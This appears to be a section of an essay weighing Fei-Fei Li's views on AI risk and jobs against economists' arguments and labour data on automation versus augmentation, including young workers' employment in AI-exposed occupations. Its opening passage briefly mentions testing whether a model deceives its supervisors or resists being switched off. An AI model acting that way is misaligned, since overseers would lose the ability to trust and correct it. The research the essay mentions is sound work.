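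This argument holds even if the probability is low. If AI had a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone (an invented figure), the expected toll would be about 80 million lives, which is more than enough to justify serious work on prevention. Some people in the industry share the worry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more of the work of building better AI.

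Li could answer that a signature is not data, and her demand for science is fair. But scientists can study these dangers, for instance by testing whether a model deceives the people supervising it or resists being switched off. Her own experience is also a reason to be careful about dismissing what seems far-fetched. In the interview that 凤凰网 published, she recalled thinking that software that could understand what was happening in a picture was still many years away. She was a little shocked by how quickly it arrived.

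Li mainly objects to what extreme talk about AI does to people. She said on Huberman Lab that "extreme doomerism" was "just freaking people out", and that extreme utopianism was disingenuous. She objects to experts telling the public that they will decide what is good for it, because this leaves people reacting to a future that others have designed. In the Bloomberg interview, she said that extinction talk distracts from real policy work. She said that AI gives people dignity and agency when it helps them do something they couldn't do before, and takes both away when it is about to replace their jobs. She partly blamed herself for failing to communicate well with the public.

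Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had taken a different view days earlier. 网易智能 reported that he denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of public fear, and said the industry deserved more criticism for not yet delivering the benefits it had promised. Knowing what causes the fear would not settle how dangerous AI is. A frightening warning can be true, and people who never hear it also lose agency because they can't act on it.

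In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophe crowd out other concerns (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In general, participants cared much more about the immediate harms, so Li seems to understand the public's priorities well. The experiments did not cover legislators, who have limited time and may well drop a bill on retraining to work on one about dangerous models.

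Slower AI development would help with both concerns. If AI companies took five years over an advance they could make in one, safety researchers would have longer to test it and workers would have longer to retrain. The two concerns are harder to reconcile when it comes to who should have powerful AI. Li wants universities to have more of the resources companies now hold, whereas someone who fears catastrophe may want fewer organisations to be able to train the most capable models. A public computing centre with strict safety rules might satisfy both, though someone would have to decide which experiments to refuse.

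## What do economists and labour data say about augmentation?

The economists whose views are closest to Li's also prefer AI that makes workers more valuable, but they doubt that employers will choose it on their own. Employment figures show no mass job losses so far, but they do show young people falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### Two economists answer her in person

Few economists have replied to Li directly. Neale Mahoney and Susan Athey did so on the Stanford Engineering panel, recorded live at the Glasshouse in New York, probably on 13 September 2025, when Stanford held an event there.

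Mahoney agreed with Li's complaint that people go straight to the word "replacement". He said innovation policy used to be about getting as much innovation as possible out of limited money and talent, and that the more interesting problem now is how to shape innovation so that it complements human skills. Li answered that this was "the human-centred AI question".

They differ on what to do first. Mahoney joked that he had no clue which jobs AI would disrupt but knew exactly what to do about it. He borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about what protections people would choose if they did not yet know their own place in society. Workers are roughly in that position with AI, so Mahoney wants a stronger safety net now. Americans who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance too, and he thought this problem would be far worse if 5% or 10% of people lost their main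 occupation. His case doesn't depend on Li being wrong, because if she is right and few jobs disappear, few people will claim the benefits.

Mahoney also offered a reassuring statistic, which he attributed to the economist David Autor, that something like 70% of today's occupations did not exist seventy years ago. This is a little off, because *New Frontiers*, by Autor and his co-authors, estimates that about 60% of American workers, not occupations, had job titles in 2018 that did not exist in 1940. The published version of the paper (2024) also finds that inventions that augment an occupation raise demand for its workers, while inventions that automate it lower demand, which supports Li's distinction. But over the past four decades, the harm from automation has grown and the benefit from augmentation has not.

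Athey wants public money for augmenting tools and care jobs. She had told McDowell (2025) that April that there is plenty of valuable work for people to do, and that the real question is whether those who need it done can pay for it. On the panel she warned, as Li had not, that if a country buys AI at a high price and uses it to automate a lot of labour, wages may fall while goods stay expensive. A poor country could then end up worse off, even if the tools save a great deal of work.

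### Why firms might automate too much

The fullest economic case for Li's aim comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at HAI, the institute she co-founded, so he is more an ally than an independent judge. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that the choice between augmentation and automation affects power as well as pay. Workers who complement a machine remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what it produces, while those it can replace have to rely on its owners' goodwill. A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but people with no bargaining power would struggle to stop a later government from ending the payments. Brynjolfsson points to free trade, where the winners were supposed to compensate the losers and largely didn't.

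He also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their day, from herding sheep to repairing carts, the Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but they would still have had clay pots and no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why companies may not choose augmentation even if it is worth more. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and labour is usually their largest cost. The tax system also favours machines. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Employers don't bear the harm that layoffs do to workers' families and towns. Brynjolfsson would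 therefore even out taxes on labour and capital and subsidise training. He prefers these broad measures to rules about particular technologies because, he says, it is hard in practice to tell which technologies complement workers and which replace them.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, reaches a similar view independently of Li. With Autor and Simon Johnson, he defines pro-worker technologies as ones that "make human skills and expertise more valuable", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026). This definition is stricter than Li's use of "augmentation". A tool that lets a novice clerk match a veteran helps the novice do the job better, but may make the veteran's expertise less valuable.

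In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese, Acemoglu argues that human and machine intelligence are so different that making one imitate the other is a waste. People learn from a few examples and from each other, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. He would rather give teachers a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle than try to replace the teachers. To encourage such tools, he proposes equal taxes on labour and capital, public money for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market where experts can sell high-quality data.

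### Is 5% in ten years still believable?

Acemoglu's essay repeats an estimate he made two years earlier, that AI would replace no more than 5% of the work people do within ten years. He assumed that by about 2030 AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up some 20% of the work in the US economy, and that firms would automate only about a quarter of that within the decade:

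20% × 25% = 5%.

The first number, the share of work AI could automate, now looks too low. Acemoglu expected complex cognitive work to come later because it needs judgement and reasoning about many things at once. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He concedes that models have advanced much faster than he and many others expected. If AI could automate half of all work and firms still adopted a quarter of that, 12.5% of all work would be automated, rising to 25% if firms adopted half.

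His forecast therefore depends mainly on slow adoption. He compares AI to electricity, which only about half of factories and homes used by the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations. He also cites the speech recognition program he has used since an injury to both arms in 1997. It was already about 95% accurate then, but after a string of corporate disasters, the version on sale today is only slightly better than the one from 2000.

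Employers do seem to be adopting AI slowly, at least in ways that affect staffing. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, which Mahoney co-wrote, reports that about 20% of US firms in the Census Bureau's survey use AI, and only 5% report any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses. But it also cites a household survey in which more than 40% of employed people use AI at work, so workers have taken it up much faster than factories took up electricity. The employment totals don't refute Acemoglu's forecast yet. With eight years of the forecast left, though, his 5% looks more like a low estimate than an upper limit.

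### Three objections to steering

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, think people like Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu worry too much about automation. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023) they argue that automating one person's task can augment many other people. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, so thousands of people who could drive but did not know the streets could do the work. If engineers had avoided automating a human skill, those people would not have had the opportunity.

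This is a strong argument against any rule that developers should never imitate what people do. The best reply is that new drivers benefit while the old ones lose, because the knowledge that protected their fares is no longer scarce. Acemoglu's definition at least requires weighing the gain in the newcomers' skills against the loss in the veterans', whereas Li's doesn't, because she usually focuses on the person using the tool.

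The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make a more sweeping objection in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that competition makes full automation unavoidable because a firm or country that keeps people in jobs machines can do more cheaply will lose to one that doesn't. They have a business interest in this conclusion, but it could still be true. If it is, Li's appeals to engineers would achieve very little.

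In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution but will spread through the economy gradually. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That leaves time for laws that set what firms may compete on. For example, Japan's minimum staffing rules apply to every nursing home, so no home can undercut the others by dropping its carers. Such laws work best for services that people need nearby. If a country required call centres to keep human staff, it could easily lose the calls to another country.

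The third objection is that job losses will be too large for steering to matter. Kai-Fu Lee predicted in 2019 that AI could displace about 40% of jobs worldwide within 15 years, a figure he now considers too low. Ganglani reports that Lee thinks analysis, strategy and a lot of execution are most at risk, and that he wants governments to tax the wealth AI creates and pass it to displaced workers.

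The best reply is that displaced workers can find other jobs. In a September 2026 report, which Ganglani also cites, the McKinsey Global Institute estimates that the US economy will lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. This is limited reassurance, because McKinsey expects only about one in seven displaced workers to have a smooth path to a new job, and 11 million may have to change occupation. Lee himself says that AI "can't take accountability", so a person must answer for every important task given to it, though one person may answer for many AI workers.

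### A ward and a call centre

In the accounts office, jobs were at risk because software took over the typing. Jobs can also be lost when a tool takes over no task and only makes everyone faster. In an invented example where no jobs are lost, a ward has 100 nurses and enough work for 120. The hospital buys a tool that lets each nurse do 20% more, so the 100 nurses can do all the work and every patient gets proper care.

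If a call centre with 100 staff buys a tool that helps each person answer 20% more calls, the tool augments everyone who uses it, because people still answer the calls. But if the number of calls stays the same, the centre now needs only about 83 people (100 ÷ 1.2).

The outcome depends on demand. The call centre would need 20% more calls to keep all 100 staff. It might get them if it passed its savings on to the companies that hire it and they offered more help by phone. Brynjolfsson gives the example of the jet engine, which made each pilot far more productive but increased demand for flights so much that airlines employed more pilots. Cheaper calls probably won't have the same effect, because people phone about a router only when it breaks.

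The call centre may not need to dismiss anyone, either. If 30 of its 100 staff leave in a normal year, it can get down to 83 in about seven months by not replacing those who leave. Its existing workers would see a better tool and no layoffs, while the loss would fall on applicants who would otherwise have been hired. Detecting harm from AI therefore requires data on hiring as well as layoffs.

### The young workers who were not hired

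The best-known data on hiring come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these data to track 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

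They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, much as in the call centre, and base pay has hardly adjusted.

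The most important result for Li's argument is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. In occupations where AI mostly complements the worker, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced people. The researchers used data from Anthropic, which sorts conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the AI.

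Among the employment data, the Canaries Dashboard, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated on 21 October 2026, comes closest to directly supporting Li's distinction, but only on automation. Young people's employment has done worse where automation makes up a higher share of AI use, but it has no clear relationship with the share that is augmentation. The conversations with Claude behind these shares also show only how people use one company's AI, and someone who works through a task with Claude this year may hand it over next year.

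The dashboard shows that employment of home health aides, Li's favourite example, has grown fastest among the youngest workers, while employment of young software developers and customer service staff has fallen. Care work is largely physical and involves relationships, so today's AI barely affects it. The growth therefore supports her view that care jobs are safe for now, but not her view that AI augments them.

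None of this proves that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Rising interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain some of the early decline. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes AI a more likely cause of the recent widening.

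The lab behind these findings is part of HAI, which Li founded. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) thanked her for feedback. She almost certainly knows the results, and HAI deserves some credit for publishing figures that complicate her message.

### Denmark and the call centres

Danish data are more reassuring. In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI saved about 3% of their time on average. According to SIEPR's summary of the research, AI had changed what people did at work but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

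The Danish study links each person's use of AI to that person's pay, which is better than inferring use from occupation. But its surveys came before most of today's AI agents, and a time saving of 3% is too small to change staffing much. US unemployment figures fit the Danish results better than they fit the findings on young workers. Since 2022, unemployment has risen 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 in the least exposed, according to SIEPR. Among recent graduates, it reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

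Researchers have good evidence from call centres on both productivity and jobs. In one large centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15%, SIEPR reports. Novices and less skilled staff gained 30%, while the most skilled gained nothing. Since AI helps beginners most, the fall in young people's employment is puzzling. A possible explanation, based on the worked example, is that if a beginner with AI can soon do as much as an experienced colleague, and the number of calls doesn't grow, the centre needs fewer beginners.

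The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures for customer service representatives fit this explanation. Employment has fallen noticeably among those aged 22 to 30 and grown in every older group, but the data cannot show whether AI is the cause.

### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations about 844 tasks done on computers. The survey ran from January to May 2025. Before rating a task, each worker had to consider whether they might lose their job or their enjoyment of the work if it were automated.

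Even so, workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of the tasks, meaning that their average rating was above 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 stood for wanting it "moderately". The support was mild, with only about 7% of tasks scoring 4 or more. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. When asked how much people and AI should collaborate, workers in 45.2% of occupations most often chose a middle level that the researchers call equal partnership.

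The second result fits Li's view. The first complicates her advice to drop the word "replace", because many workers would like a machine to replace them at filling in forms, provided they keep the rest of the job. The survey left out physical work, such as lifting patients or cleaning floors, and its volunteers came from online platforms, so they may like technology more than most people do.

Shao and colleagues also compared workers' wishes with the products of start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a leading investor in young technology companies. About 41% of the matches between companies and tasks were in areas where workers had little desire for automation. Investors can keep funding such products because employers buy them, and workers who would like help with other tasks have no part in the purchase.
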